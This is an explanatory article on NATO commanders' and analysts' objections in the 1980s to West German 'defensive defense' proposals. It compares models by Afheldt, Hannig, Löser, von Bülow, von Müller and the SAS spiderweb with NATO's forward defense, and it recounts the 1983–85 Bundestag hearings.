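# Military objections to defensive defense in NATO in the 1980s

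## The central front and NATO's plan to defend it

Defensive defense was the idea that NATO, the alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Western Europe, should guard Central Europe with forces that could defeat an invasion but not launch one. West German analysts and some officers developed several versions of it in the 1970s and 1980s, often under the name non-offensive defense. The expected invader was the Warsaw Pact, the alliance of the Soviet Union and its East European satellites. NATO never adopted the idea. Its commanders, several defense ministries and many analysts argued that it would make a Soviet attack both more likely and harder to stop. Much of their case rested on the geography of the central front, the armies that faced each other there in the 1980s, and the plan NATO already had.

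### The ground and the armies

The central front was the border between West Germany and its Warsaw Pact neighbors, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. NATO expected the main attack there. Much of the terrain suits tanks, especially on the northern plain, and Western Europe's industry and capitals lay behind it. A defeat in Norway or Turkey would have hurt the alliance, but according to *The NATO Central Region and the Balance of Uncertainty*, an article in the CIA's archive, losing West Germany would have shattered both NATO's defense structure and the European Economic Community.

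West Germany had almost no room to fall back. In *The Soviet/Warsaw Pact Ground Forces Threat to Europe* (1987), the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, put the distance from the inner-German border to the English Channel at less than 500 km, while Warsaw Pact territory stretched back thousands of kilometers into the Soviet Union. About 30 percent of West Germany's people and industry lay within 100 km of the border, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense* (1987). A 100 km withdrawal, which a Russian general could have treated as a maneuver, would have given up Hamburg, Hanover and Kassel.

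Estimates of the Warsaw Pact's lead varied with who was counting. In May 1982 NATO released its first unclassified comparison of the two sides' forces. For northern and central Europe, it counted 104 Warsaw Pact divisions with 27,200 tanks against 39 NATO divisions with 7,700. The comparison also served a political purpose. A copy survives in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *WHORM Subject File Code* (2023), a folder of White House papers on the alliance. The folder also holds a memo in which National Security Council staff hope the paper will become the definitive reference on the balance, and a press statement that uses it to call for reversing a "dangerous trend."

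The count left out France, which belonged to the alliance but not to its military command. It also gave Soviet divisions at home the same weight as those already in East Germany. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, about 57 Warsaw Pact divisions were in East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, 26 of them Soviet. Another 38 were in the western Soviet Union, but most of them needed extensive mobilization before they could fight.

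Counts for the whole of Europe differed just as much. *NATO battlefield strategy for the conventional defense of Central Europe* (Geary, 1987) used US estimates that included forces able to reach Europe quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* gave figures from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body. A later issue of Air & Space Forces Magazine printed NATO's count alongside the one the Soviet Union published in January 1989.

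| Count of main battle tanks in Europe | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US estimates for 1986 (Geary) | 32,000 | 19,600 | 1.6 to 1 |
| London institute, 1988–89 (Los Angeles Times) | 53,000 | 22,200 | 2.4 to 1 |
| NATO, 1988–89 (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | 51,500 | 16,424 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Soviet Union, 1989 (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | 59,470 | 30,690 | 1.9 to 1 |

Even by Moscow's own figures, the Warsaw Pact had nearly twice as many tanks as NATO. But the London institute counted slightly more troops on NATO's side, 2.34 million to 2.14 million. NATO was therefore short of armor and artillery rather than troops, and it was also short of time. According to NATO's 1982 paper, Soviet reinforcements had to travel about 650 km and American ones about 6,000 km. Of the 13 American divisions in North America that might come, at most three could arrive quickly by air. The rest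 would come by sea, and until they landed, some 42 divisions would have to hold the front.

### How NATO expected the attack to come

Soviet writers on war stressed speed and surprise. Against NATO this meant reaching its nuclear weapons, airfields and headquarters before the allies had mobilized, before the Americans landed, and before the member governments could agree to use nuclear weapons at all. The attacker would mass on a few narrow sectors, pierce the defense and move into the rear faster than anyone could close the gap. Soldiers call this a breakthrough. NATO thought the likeliest places were the British, Belgian, Dutch and Danish sectors, because the American and West German corps were stronger. (A corps is a force of several divisions.)

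To keep up the pressure, the Soviet army arranged its forces in successive waves, or echelons. The first echelon would fight its way into the defense. The second would start fresh from some distance back and attack on a schedule to exploit any gaps the first had opened. Unlike an ordinary reserve, which a commander held for emergencies, the second echelon had its objectives before the war began. Units of every size followed this pattern. A regiment had two echelons of battalions, and the theater had a second echelon of armies that would arrive from the western Soviet Union days after the start. NATO called these later waves the follow-on forces. Separate formations, the operational maneuver groups, would go through any gap early and drive deep into NATO's rear without their usual supply lines.

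Western analysts were less sure of this picture than the diagrams of the time suggest. The Office of Technology Assessment called the evidence on Soviet concepts patchy. It cited one estimate that put 20 to 25 divisions in the first echelon against the central front, where the ground could hold well over 30, so the Soviets could have put more of their strength into the first attack. That would have left fewer targets for Follow-On Forces Attack, NATO's concept of striking follow-on forces far behind the front. It was also unclear how much warning NATO would get. Its planners reportedly assumed about 96 hours, and some observers expected less.

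### Forward defense

NATO's plan on the ground was forward defense, a commitment to fight at or near the West German border and not trade territory for time. Until 1954, according to the West German armed forces' own history, *Cold War*, NATO had planned to begin its defense at the Rhine, which would have given up most of the country. West German rearmament changed the plan for two reasons. It gave NATO three more corps, enough to man the whole front, and, as Geary points out, the West Germans would have gained nothing by contributing those corps to an army that planned to abandon them.

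By the 1980s eight national corps stood side by side from the Elbe to the Austrian border: three West German, two American, and one each from Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands. Planners called this the layer cake. The sectors ranged in width from 35 km for the Belgians to 200 km for one of the West German corps. NATO mixed the nationalities deliberately, so that an attack almost anywhere would be an attack on several countries. The arrangement also created boundaries between armies with different equipment and different ideas of how to fight.

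*Manoeuvre Warfare As A Challenge To The Former Strategic Concept* examines the corps plans, which came to light after the Cold War. The plans had three stages. About a third of each corps would first delay the enemy near the border for at least 24 hours. The rest would use that time to prepare the main line, 5 to 30 km inside West Germany, where they would block the attack and launch short counterattacks. If the enemy broke through, larger reserves would strike him deep inside the corps area and try to regain the lost ground. Once an army group, the command above the corps, had committed all its reserves, nuclear weapons became an option.

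The northern army group, which held the plain, could count on only one reserve division until the British general Sir Nigel Bagnall took command in 1983. He raised the number to four, mostly by claiming reserves that belonged to the corps. Bagnall also thought that NATO was interpreting forward defense too literally and leaving itself no room to maneuver. In the 1970s the British corps had gone further, planning to draw the enemy into prepared killing zones well behind the main line. This would have opened a gap of about 40 km on the flank of the West German corps to its north. The West Germans protested, and the argument lasted until the late 1980s.

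Under Bagnall's concept, NATO would extend its fire into enemy territory but send no ground formations across the border. In that sense the army's plan was already defensive, but supporters of defensive defense wanted an army that could not cross the border even if a government changed the plan.

### Flexible response and the nuclear decision

The strategy behind the ground plan was flexible response, which NATO adopted in 1967. In the 1950s the alliance had threatened massive nuclear retaliation for almost any attack, and its conventional forces were little more than a tripwire. That threat lost credibility once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. NATO (1968) set out three responses in its place. Direct defense meant defeating the attack at the level the enemy had chosen, by "physically preventing the enemy from taking what he wants." Deliberate escalation meant widening or intensifying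 the war in controlled steps until the cost to the enemy exceeded the expected gain. General nuclear response meant massive strikes on Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and, if required, cities.

Direct defense is a form of deterrence by denial, which discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. Antitank missiles along a river deter by denial if the attacker expects to lose his tanks at the crossing. The other two responses rely on deterrence by punishment, the threat to destroy or seize something the attacker values whether or not his attack succeeds. A nuclear missile aimed at his airfields deters in this way, because he could cross the river and still lose more than he gained. Punishment did not have to be nuclear. NATO listed opening another front among the possible steps of deliberate escalation, and that requires forces that can attack.

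Bonn cared a great deal about deterrence by punishment. The West German defense ministry argued in its 1979 White Paper that an aggressor facing only conventional forces could calculate and limit his risk, whereas nuclear weapons made the risk incalculable. *Germany and NATO*, a 1987 book from the US National Defense University, recounts an American visitor asking at the ministry whether NATO should strengthen its conventional forces. A senior official replied that it absolutely should, because the nuclear threshold (the point at which NATO would have to use nuclear weapons) must be raised. Then he added, quietly, "not too far." A long conventional war fought across West Germany might have left the country little better off than a limited nuclear one, and officials did not want to make a conventional war look safe to start. The Americans, on whom the final escalation would fall, generally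 wanted to put off the nuclear decision as long as possible. According to von Bremen's *Imagining the Third World War*, this quarrel ran through the alliance throughout the 1970s.

In practice, NATO's commanders did not think they could put off the decision to use nuclear weapons for long. General Bernard Rogers, the American who was Supreme Allied Commander in Europe until June 1987, told the Senate that March that NATO would face it "fairly quickly" if attacked conventionally. His main reason was that NATO could not keep its forces supplied with trained replacements, ammunition and reserve equipment. Stocks of modern artillery shells, air-to-air missiles and several other items stood below five days' supply or under 30 percent of the requirement, while the Warsaw Pact had enough supplies stored forward in Central Europe for 60 to 90 days.

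Rogers gave no number of days, but it is fair to infer from those stocks that a decision would have come within the first week or so. The Belgian general Robert Close had been even more pessimistic in the mid-1970s, when he wrote that Warsaw Pact forces could reach the Rhine in 48 hours. Other senior NATO officers replied that he had misrepresented the situation. Rogers did not expect an attack, but he feared that a hopeless conventional balance would let Moscow intimidate Western Europe without one.

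### A public dispute

For most of this time, the subject was discussed mainly by staff officers and specialists, until a dispute over missiles made it public. In 1977 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe from late 1983 and to offer negotiations in the meantime. Large crowds protested in 1983 as the first American missiles arrived. Most West Germans were willing to defend their country, but in polls they opposed by at least three to one any defense that used battlefield nuclear weapons on its soil. The missile debate made them aware that NATO's official strategy might involve such use. *Alternative Defense* (Dean, 1987) traces the steady stream of proposals for reorganizing NATO's forces to this controversy. If the alliance was to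 rely less on nuclear weapons, it needed another way to stop a tank attack.

Rogers, the best-known opponent of defensive defense, complained that it would put no Warsaw Pact territory at risk. His successor, General John Galvin, also objected, as did the defense ministry in Bonn, which believed that any loss of unpredictability would weaken deterrence. Analysts who shared their opposition included Charles Dick, a British specialist on the Soviet army based at Sandhurst, and the American Stephen Flanagan. David Gates, a British scholar, published a survey of the West German debate in 1987 and later a book on the whole subject, *Nonoffensive Defence* (1991). Hostile journalists called the idea "defenseless defense."

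Soldiers argued on both sides of this debate, though it often sounded like a quarrel between soldiers and civilians. Among the proponents whose work Dean cites, Jochen Löser was a retired major general, Norbert Hannig a former air force officer and Wilhelm Nolte a lieutenant colonel. One of the earliest plans of this kind came from Bogislaw von Bonin, a colonel who was helping to design the new West German army in the 1950s.

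## What the defensive proposals were

The plans for defensive defense differed so much that a fatal objection to one might not apply to another. Mahncke, Borkenhagen and colleagues (1986) argued for and against them in separate essays in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, a West German political journal. Franz Borkenhagen, who worked for one of the groups designing such plans, counted at least six West German models by then. Most used light infantry to cover the border region, gave reservists more of the fighting, and assigned a different kind of force to each zone of the battlefield. Some designers wanted to do without tanks, while others thought a defense needed them and looked for ways to make them useless for an invasion.

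### Plans without tanks

Horst Afheldt, a West German military analyst, opened the debate with a book in 1976. Mengelkamp and Vincent (2026), in *Europäische Verteidigung*, trace the idea to a fear, shared by officials in Bonn, that a conventional war could be as ruinous as a nuclear one. Afheldt concluded that West Germany's forces had to make war less likely, and that using them must not amount to suicide.

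Afheldt proposed to replace the tank army with small infantry teams, or "techno-commandos," spread over the whole of West Germany and armed with shoulder-fired guided missiles to destroy Soviet tanks. The social scientist Lutz Unterseher writes in *Ukraine* (2024), which proposes a similar defense for that country, that the teams would have stood on constant alert. Fixed rocket artillery farther back would have concentrated its fire wherever an attack threatened to break through the network of teams. Afheldt planned no mobile formations at all. An attacker would have found no front to pierce or army to surround, only successive teams that might each destroy a few tanks. Afheldt also wanted a minimum nuclear deterrent, a small force that would discourage nuclear attack and have no role on the battlefield.

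Critics called the first version of Afheldt's plan one-dimensional, arguing that Soviet infantry could clear out the missile teams and open the road for the tanks. In 1983 Afheldt published a transitional version, the "porcupine defense," which added a mobile armored component. The objection that his model had no tanks therefore applies to the first version.

Norbert Hannig, the former air force officer, concentrated the defense at the border. His "fire barrier" was a strip of ground that the defender would saturate with fire, much of it automated, as soon as an invader entered. In *After Conventional Cuts*, the American researchers Conetta and Knight (1990) compared the main models and grouped Hannig's with Afheldt's first one. Both did without maneuver units (forces that fight by moving, such as tank and mechanized battalions) and relied heavily on advanced weapons. Both also sharply separated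 the zone for direct fire, which is aimed at visible targets, from the zone for indirect fire, such as artillery and rockets. Hannig's barrier would have given up much less ground than Afheldt's net, but there would presumably have been less defense behind it if it failed.

### A shield and a sword

Jochen Löser, a retired major general, and Andreas von Bülow, the defense spokesman of the Social Democrats in the West German parliament, each divided the army into a "shield" of light infantry and a "sword" made up of NATO's existing tank formations. Löser's infantry would be highly mobile and maneuver around minefields and other prepared obstacles. Von Bülow's would stay more or less in place, dispersed through a belt 40 to 60 km deep at a density of about 450 infantrymen per 100 square kilometers. The infantry net would make NATO less dependent on tanks, and the remaining tanks would retake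 lost ground. Von Bülow hoped that the Warsaw Pact would reorganize in the same way, and in 1988 he published a version for both alliances.

Albrecht von Müller, of the Max Planck Society's research program on defense policy, called his plan "integrated defense." It had three zones. The first, for sensors and long-range fire, began 5 km inside West Germany and reached up to 50 km into East Germany. Combat drones and mines able to pick out their own targets would attack the invader there. Behind it was an infantry zone 25 km deep, where 40,000 active soldiers and 80,000 reservists would fight among obstacles with precision-guided weapons. NATO's heavy armor in the third zone would destroy any forces that got through. Von Müller would have spread these tank units out more widely than NATO did but kept nearly as many.

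These three plans answered the military objection that infantry alone cannot retake ground, but they were less convincing as a promise not to invade. Conetta and Knight, who preferred a different model, pointed out that a belt of light infantry 25 km deep would not reassure Moscow if a conventional tank army stood just behind it. The ability to strike 50 km into East Germany under von Müller's plan and the mobility of Löser's shield would have made this problem worse.

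### The spider in the web

The model that Conetta and Knight preferred came from the Study Group on Alternative Security Policy (SAS, from its German initials), a European group of serving soldiers, politicians, scientists and military experts chaired by Unterseher. Around 1980 the group started from Afheldt's net but soon came to doubt it. Unterseher describes a defense made up only of missile teams as a "tactical and technological monoculture." An enemy who could counter the missiles could have defeated the whole defense. The group first replaced some of the missiles, which were expensive, with rapid-firing cannon. Then it began to consider mobile forces that would fight inside the net.

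Between 1983 and 1985 SAS designed its own web, in which the density of troops increased with depth. It took the principle from the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who had described a "contracting funnel" in which an attacker meets light resistance at first and then more and more until he is stuck. A denser web cost more, and most of its infantry would probably never see the enemy because attackers concentrate on a few sectors. To limit the cost, SAS proposed filling the rear of the web mainly with reservists.

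The 1988 version called for a strip 14 km deep along the border, filled with sensors and mines. The web behind it would be up to 72 km deep and contain 450 infantry battalions, all West German. A third of the battalions, made up entirely of active soldiers, would hold the first 36 km, and the rest would hold the second 36 km. Three quarters of the men in these rear battalions would be reservists who lived nearby and could be in position within a day of mobilization.

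Each battalion in the forward half would be responsible for a square with sides of 12 km. An attack on a front 12 km wide would meet three battalions, some 2,000 men, in the first 36 km of the web. So few infantry could not have stopped a tank division alone, and SAS did not expect them to. Grin and Unterseher (1988), in *The spiderweb defense*, gave them four tasks: to delay and wear down the invader, to supply information and communications to the mobile troops, to hide and protect those troops with obstacles and electronic jamming, and to resupply them from camouflaged depots. Each small team would have several hardened positions to move between. Its weapons would include mines, mortars, automated antitank launchers and small attack drones guided through an optical fiber. A team would usually help its neighbors by firing across the boundary from its own sector.

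The "spider" was a force of 150 mobile battalions, 70 West German and 80 allied, with about 200,000 men counting their artillery and supply troops. Cavalry, the light armored units that scout and screen, would have been toward the front, mechanized infantry throughout the web, and most tank battalions toward the rear. Including the forces that guarded the rear areas, West Germany would have mobilized 800,000 men, about 200,000 fewer than its wartime plans then required.

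According to Conetta and Knight, the whole force would have had about 2,350 tanks, less than a third of NATO's 1982 count. The two figures do not cover exactly the same area, but the cut would clearly have been deep.

SAS thought these tanks could not invade anyone because they would depend on the web's depots and buried cables for fuel, ammunition and much of their information. Not needing long supply columns would make them more agile at home, but they would quickly lose strength outside the web. Unterseher admits that such a force might still cross the border, but he thinks doing so would make no military sense. This is a weaker guarantee than Afheldt's, whose army would have had nothing to cross with. A later government that wanted to invade could have bought the missing supply trucks, although this would have taken time and the neighbors would probably have noticed.

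| Model | Zones and depth | Troops | Tanks | Reach across the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afheldt, 1976 | One net over all of West Germany | Small missile teams, with fixed rocket artillery behind them | None (the 1983 version added some armor) | None |
| Hannig | Fire barrier along the border | — | None | No maneuver units to cross with |
| Löser | Mobile light infantry around obstacles, plus armor | — | NATO's armored units | Armor could cross |
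| Von Bülow | Static infantry, 40–60 km deep, plus armor | About 450 infantry per 100 square km | NATO's armored units, with a smaller role | Armor could cross |
| Von Müller | Fire zone 5 km deep, infantry zone 25 km deep, armor behind | 40,000 active and 80,000 reserve infantry, plus armor | Nearly as many as NATO had | Fire to 50 km; armor could cross |
| SAS, 1988 | Sensor and mine strip 14 km deep, then a web up to 72 km deep | 300,000 in the web, 200,000 in the mobile force | About 2,350 | Weak outside the web |

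The SAS troop numbers come from Grin and Unterseher, and most of the other figures come from Conetta and Knight. A dash means that Conetta and Knight give no figure.

### A battle in the web

Conetta and Knight described how SAS expected a battle to go. If several Soviet divisions attacked on a narrow sector, they would first have to cross the strip of sensors and mines. The sensors would locate them, and artillery and rockets would fire on them while they were still crossing. Some cavalry might engage them there too. The strip would not stop a large attack, but the attacker would lose vehicles in it, and the defender would know that the war had begun and where.

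The second phase starts when the weakened force enters the web. The infantry teams can now see the enemy and direct fire much more accurately. Minefields and quickly laid obstacles slow the attacker's columns and push them onto certain routes. SAS also intended to make it difficult for him to work out what he is facing, so the web would give off many false signals, some from devices that imitate a moving column of vehicles. The resistance forces him to commit his main strength early, which reveals the roads he means to use. The defender has held back most of his armor and can place it accordingly.

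Throughout the battle the mobile battalions make short attacks on the flanks of the enemy columns and then withdraw into the web. In the third phase these attacks become more frequent and heavier, and division and corps artillery joins in to help create a bottleneck. Once the columns have slowed enough, the defender puts a holding force in front of them. The web infantry can often provide much of this force, which leaves the tanks free to attack. In the last phase the tanks move around or encircle the stalled columns and destroy them.

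Grin and Unterseher explained the principle in terms of momentum, the product of mass and speed. A fast armored offensive depends on momentum, so the defender can beat it by reducing either its mass or its speed. The web would mainly slow the attacker, and the spider would reduce its mass. Grin and Unterseher also thought the combination would confuse the enemy commander, because the situation would change faster than he could respond. The sequence requires a good deal of coordination. The mobile battalions have to arrive at the right place while the enemy is still slow, and the cables and depots they depend on have to survive in the sector under attack.

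SAS calculated in 1988 that the force could defeat any likely Warsaw Pact attack within 35 to 45 km of the border. Given the 14 km strip, this would happen in the forward half of the web, among the active soldiers and before the attacker reached the denser zone behind them. The 300 rear battalions would then have been mostly a backup. Conetta and Knight accepted that proving the claim would take many field trials and combat simulations, and critics thought that Soviet artillery and infantry could break the web.

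### Why the designers spread their forces out

Afheldt put the nuclear argument first, which explains why he went further than anyone else in breaking up the army. An offensive requires a commander to mass tanks, artillery and supplies in a small area, where they are a worthwhile target for a nuclear warhead. An army that prepares large counterattacks therefore gives its enemy a military reason to use nuclear weapons, and the reason becomes stronger if the counterattack succeeds and carries the fighting onto the enemy's territory. If the army consists of thousands of scattered missile teams, a nuclear strike on any one of them gains the attacker almost nothing. Unterseher calls this the "no-target philosophy."

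Dieter Mahncke, a political scientist on the staff of the West German president, set out the objections in his 1986 essay. He thought it reasonable to expect that a defender who really thinned out his forces would reduce the incentive for a nuclear strike. But several of the models kept massed armor farther back, which could restore that incentive. An attacker might also strike cities to break the defenders' morale, and would be more tempted to do so the more trouble the scattered teams gave him. He could also overrun a valuable target or bomb it with conventional weapons instead, and Soviet planning was moving in that direction. Mahncke thought the threat of retaliation held a nuclear power back, and that a shortage of targets had little effect.

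His point about massed armor counts against the models of Löser, von Bülow and von Müller. It counts less against SAS, whose tanks would have massed only briefly, although Conetta and Knight conceded that the mobile battalions would remain valuable targets. His points about cities and retaliation apply to every model. Afheldt in effect accepted the point about retaliation, since he kept a nuclear deterrent in his model. Dispersal would have removed one military reason for using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, but the designers still needed something else to address the other reasons.

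Their second reason was that a defensive force gives other states less cause to start a war. Unterseher distinguishes preventive war, which a state starts because it fears that a neighbor is growing too strong, from pre-emptive attack, which it launches in a crisis because it expects to be hit first. A force that cannot invade gives no cause for preventive war, and one that cannot make a sudden, massive strike on the other side's key positions gives no cause for pre-emptive attack. If the force also has few concentrated targets, the other side gains little by striking first.

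Proponents wanted any two hostile states, A and B, to meet two conditions, D(A) > O(B) and D(B) > O(A), where D is defensive strength and O is offensive strength. Each side could then hold off the other. Equal numbers do not guarantee this, because two equal tank armies may both be better at attacking than at holding. Tanks raise both D and O, so when A buys more of them to meet its own condition, it may break B's, and B will respond. Infantry in prepared positions raises D and leaves O almost unchanged, so A can make itself safer without alarming B. Afheldt borrowed a test from Immanuel Kant for the same purpose. Under it, a state should arm only in a way it could accept as the rule for every state.

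Conetta and Knight thought the difference would matter most in a crisis. NATO's heavy battalions would have had to move 50 km or more toward the border to reach their positions, and Moscow could have taken this for preparation to attack. Local reservists walking to their bunkers would not have caused such alarm. Mahncke was not persuaded that there was a problem. He wrote that Western publics did not find NATO's forces provocative and that there was little sign the Soviet leadership did.

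The third reason was to limit the damage to West Germany if war came anyway. Unterseher argues that destruction comes from large formations maneuvering across the country and from concentrated strikes on valuable military targets, and that a web would reduce both. Afheldt's net would have let the fighting spread as far as the attacker could get, while SAS hoped to finish it within about 45 km of the border. Mahncke doubted that either model could be relied on to protect the country much, because the damage would depend on whether the attacker fought the way the defender intended, both while advancing and when the defender tried to drive him out.

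## The objection that defensive defense gives up West German territory

Critics objected that defensive defense, which was meant to spare West Germany, would give up part of its territory. West Germany had joined NATO and raised an army on the understanding that the alliance would defend it at the border. A net of infantry wears an attacker down over distance, so it has to let the attacker in first. The critics argued that the battle would then run through West German towns and that Soviet troops would hold some of the country at least for a time, so following the plan would break the alliance's promise.

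Unlike most of the military objections, this one would apply even if Afheldt's net of missile teams had worked. If the teams had destroyed the last Soviet tank just short of the Rhine, everyone living between the border and the river would still have had fighting near their homes, and many would also have lived under occupation.

### The promise of defense at the border

The West German defense ministry promised forward defense in its White Papers, which were periodic statements of defense policy. *Does NATO Need a New Conventional Operational Strategy?* (Morin 1980), a study by an American lieutenant colonel at the US Army War College, summarizes one of them. The ministry's definition of forward defense included minimizing damage and retaking any ground the enemy won. The ministry saw no alternative, and it considered any loss of territory unacceptable because of where the country's people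 and industry lay. Morin also quotes Franz-Joseph Schulze, a West German general who had held a senior NATO command in Central Europe. Schulze thought NATO could not afford a strategy of "trading ground--and population--in order to gain time," but he added that forward defense did not have to be static.

Mahncke argued in a 1986 essay in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* that any plan had to give up as little space as possible, end the fighting as early as possible and limit the damage as far as possible. He thought many of the alternative plans clearly failed the first requirement. He called them "backward defense" (*Rückwärts-Verteidigung*), reversing an older German word for forward defense. In his view, their most serious fault was that they deliberately accepted losing ground and fighting at home. Their designers thought people might accept such losses in return for less destruction,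 but Mahncke doubted it.

Officials in Bonn had reached much the same view. Heinz Magenheimer, an Austrian military historian, explained in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (1984) why they had mostly rejected the models of Löser and Afheldt. Both models accepted considerable losses of ground from the outset, and the land between the border and the Rhine was too shallow and too densely settled for the large attacks needed to win it back.

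### NATO's own plan also gave ground

The promise was less firm than the White Papers suggested. NATO had only ever defended as far forward as its forces allowed. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the alliance's supreme commander in the 1960s, acknowledged this in a passage that Morin quotes.

Even in the 1980s, the corps plans began with a delaying battle between the border and the main line. *Manoeuvre Warfare As A Challenge To The Former Strategic Concept* describes this as trading space for time, which Schulze had warned against, though on a much smaller scale than in Afheldt's proposal. The British corps at first wanted to place its main line as far back as the Weser River, until the army group pressed it to move the line east.

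Mahncke knew that critics of forward defense would point to this. He replied that keeping a demand that a stronger defense might one day meet is different from dropping it at the outset. He was right politically, because as long as Bonn insisted on forward defense, it could ask its allies for more troops and object when one of them planned to fight too far back, as the West German corps did, with some success, over British plans. A government that had adopted Afheldt's net would have had no grounds to object. The difference was slight for people in the first 30 km, because the army would have fought around their homes under either plan.

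According to Mengelkamp and Vincent, Afheldt answered that NATO's existing army could neither credibly hold the border nor retake lost territory. As evidence, he cited his critics' repeated claim that NATO could hold out for only a few days without nuclear weapons. If they were right, forward defense meant a few days' fighting near the border followed by nuclear war, much of it probably on West German soil.

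His premise was sound, and Rogers was still telling the US Senate much the same thing in 1987. Magenheimer reported that most experts expected a conventional defense near the border to hold against a full-scale attack for only a very limited time, even if the main allies mobilized fairly smoothly. NATO would then have had to choose between nuclear weapons and surrender. The West German political scientist Wolfgang Schlör, writing in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters* (1990), expected trouble even earlier if the attack came at short notice. The first units to arrive would have had to spread out across the whole front until the rest came. NATO could not have formed a coherent line in that time, and he thought breakthroughs very likely.

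But Afheldt's reply shows only that NATO might have lost the ground too, not that his net would have lost less. In his first model, only the missile teams and the fixed rocket artillery would have kept the fighting away from the Rhine. Supporters of forward defense also expected to keep the enemy out for as long as possible and then threaten escalation, so that Moscow would stop while most of West Germany was still free. Holding out for a few days might have been enough.

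Much therefore depended on whether Moscow believed the nuclear threat. If it did, forward defense protected more territory than any net could. If it did not, NATO would have had to choose between losing West Germany and devastating it. Mahncke observed that the same doubts applied to every alternative plan that kept nuclear weapons as a last resort. They did not apply to Afheldt's plan, which kept such weapons only to deter a nuclear attack, but that plan left no other way to save the country if the net failed.

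### Mobile defense would have cost more ground

Some soldiers disliked forward defense for reasons unrelated to Afheldt. Morin called the troops along the border a "thin blue line" that the Soviets could pierce wherever they chose to concentrate. He proposed a mobile battle that would begin at the border and extend at least 100 km into West Germany, through the strip where almost a third of the population lived.

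American advocates of maneuver warfare, which aims to defeat an enemy through speed and surprise more than attrition, also attacked forward defense. Mengelkamp and Vincent point out that a war of large maneuvers inside West Germany would have spread across the entire country and caused destruction that no West German party could accept. NATO could have avoided this by maneuvering in East Germany and Czechoslovakia instead, but many politicians in Bonn feared that such attacks would lead to nuclear war.

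The objection is therefore to defense in depth. A tank army that falls back to gain room for a counterstroke temporarily gives up as much land as an infantry net does. The commander may hope to retake it sooner, but the people living there have much the same experience.

The argument has since returned in the Baltic states, but there the more defensive plan is the one meant to keep the territory. Drawing on the political scientist Lukas Milevski, Mengelkamp and Vincent argue that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania cannot accept a mobile defense that gives up ground to set up a counterattack, because Russian troops might massacre civilians in the abandoned towns, as they did in 2022 at Bucha, near Kyiv. The two researchers want the defenders to hold prepared positions and stop an advance as early as possible, and they recommend the SAS model as a source of ideas.

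### Who would have been attacked first

The layer cake of national corps gave NATO another reason to defend at the border, since a Soviet leader who hoped to split the alliance could not have fought West Germany alone. In the White Paper that Morin cites, the ministry valued the five American divisions partly because, with them in place, any attack would strike US forces from the start. Some writers called these troops a "hostage force" whose losses would make escalation almost automatic.

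Only West Germans were to serve as infantry in the SAS web, so most of the first soldiers to die would have come from one country, and the other governments would have had some time to consider whether to join the fighting. Mahncke noted that none of the designers explicitly wanted to leave the alliance, but he thought some of their plans would create considerable problems for the system of mixed deployment at the front.

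SAS partly answered this objection by planning for the allies to supply more than half of its mobile battalions, which would fight inside the web from early on. Allied troops would therefore probably have seen combat before the attacker had gone 45 km. But someone would have had to order these battalions forward, and their governments could have hesitated, whereas a corps holding a stretch of border is at war as soon as the enemy crosses it. NATO expected to have to decide within days whether to use nuclear weapons, so even a short delay would have mattered.

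The existing deployment also had weaknesses. Magenheimer noted that many American, Dutch and Belgian units had peacetime bases badly placed for their wartime sectors. He thought the defense ministry could hardly claim, as it had in its 1983 White Paper, that most of NATO's available forces were stationed near the border. Both American corps belonged to the southern army group, whereas NATO thought a breakthrough was most likely farther north. An attack confined to the northern plain might have met no American corps in its first days. The mixed line therefore offered its best guarantee against a general offensive that gave the allies enough warning to reach their positions. A West German net would have weakened that guarantee in every case, and none of the designers' replies resolves this problem.

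### The hearings in Bonn

The Bundestag, the West German parliament, examined the alternatives in public hearings that the Social Democrats had requested in June 1983. The government explained its position to the defense committee in October 1983, and the committee then questioned 26 experts, including Afheldt, on five days between November 28 and February 6, 1984. Theodor Ebert, who wanted unarmed civilian resistance in place of military defense, submitted a statement.

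The committee voted a year later, in February 1985. Its majority came from the governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats. In the committee's report and recommendation, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses* (1985), they concluded that the hearings had clearly shown there was no alternative to flexible response for the time being, and reported that a large majority of the experts agreed.

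This was a verdict on NATO's strategy as a whole. The majority mentioned forward defense only once in its text, writing that the foreign troops stationed in West Germany under forward defense stood for the alliance's resolve to meet a common threat together. It did not compare how much ground NATO would have lost under the various models. The majority also accepted part of Afheldt's case. One of the suggestions from the hearings that it listed as useful was to reduce NATO's dependence on the early use of nuclear weapons, mainly by withdrawing short-range ones and strengthening conventional forces.

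The Social Democrats heard the same testimony but drew different conclusions. Their own motion said several questions were still open, including whether NATO could add elements of area defense, the use of many small units spread over a deep zone, to forward defense. The majority voted the motion down. On March 27, 1985, Scheer, Horn and colleagues (1985) put nearly the same text to the full Bundestag as an amendment (*Änderungsantrag*). They wrote that completely replacing the existing strategy would be neither feasible nor affordable. The party officially sought only to reform forward defense, even though its defense spokesman, von Bülow, was designing an infantry net.

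The ministry had already begun to add some depth to the defense. Magenheimer described a gradual expansion of the territorial army, the West German forces that guarded the rear. By mid-1984 the government had placed two home defense brigades under NATO and assigned 15 home defense regiments to the regional commands. Officials remained skeptical of militia units and accepted troops in the rear only as a supplement to the line at the border.

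### How much ground each plan would have given up

The models differ so much in depth that it helps to set them beside NATO's plan and Morin's.

| Plan | Where it would have fought the main battle |
|---|---|
| Hannig | In a fire barrier along the border |
| NATO corps plans | On a line 5–30 km inside West Germany, with reserves to strike deeper breakthroughs |
| Von Müller | In an infantry zone ending about 30 km inside, with armor behind it |
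| SAS, 1988 | In the web, defeating the attack within 35–45 km |
| Von Bülow | In an infantry belt 40–60 km deep, with armor to retake ground |
| Morin, 1980 | In mobile engagements over at least 100 km |
| Afheldt, 1976 | Anywhere in West Germany |

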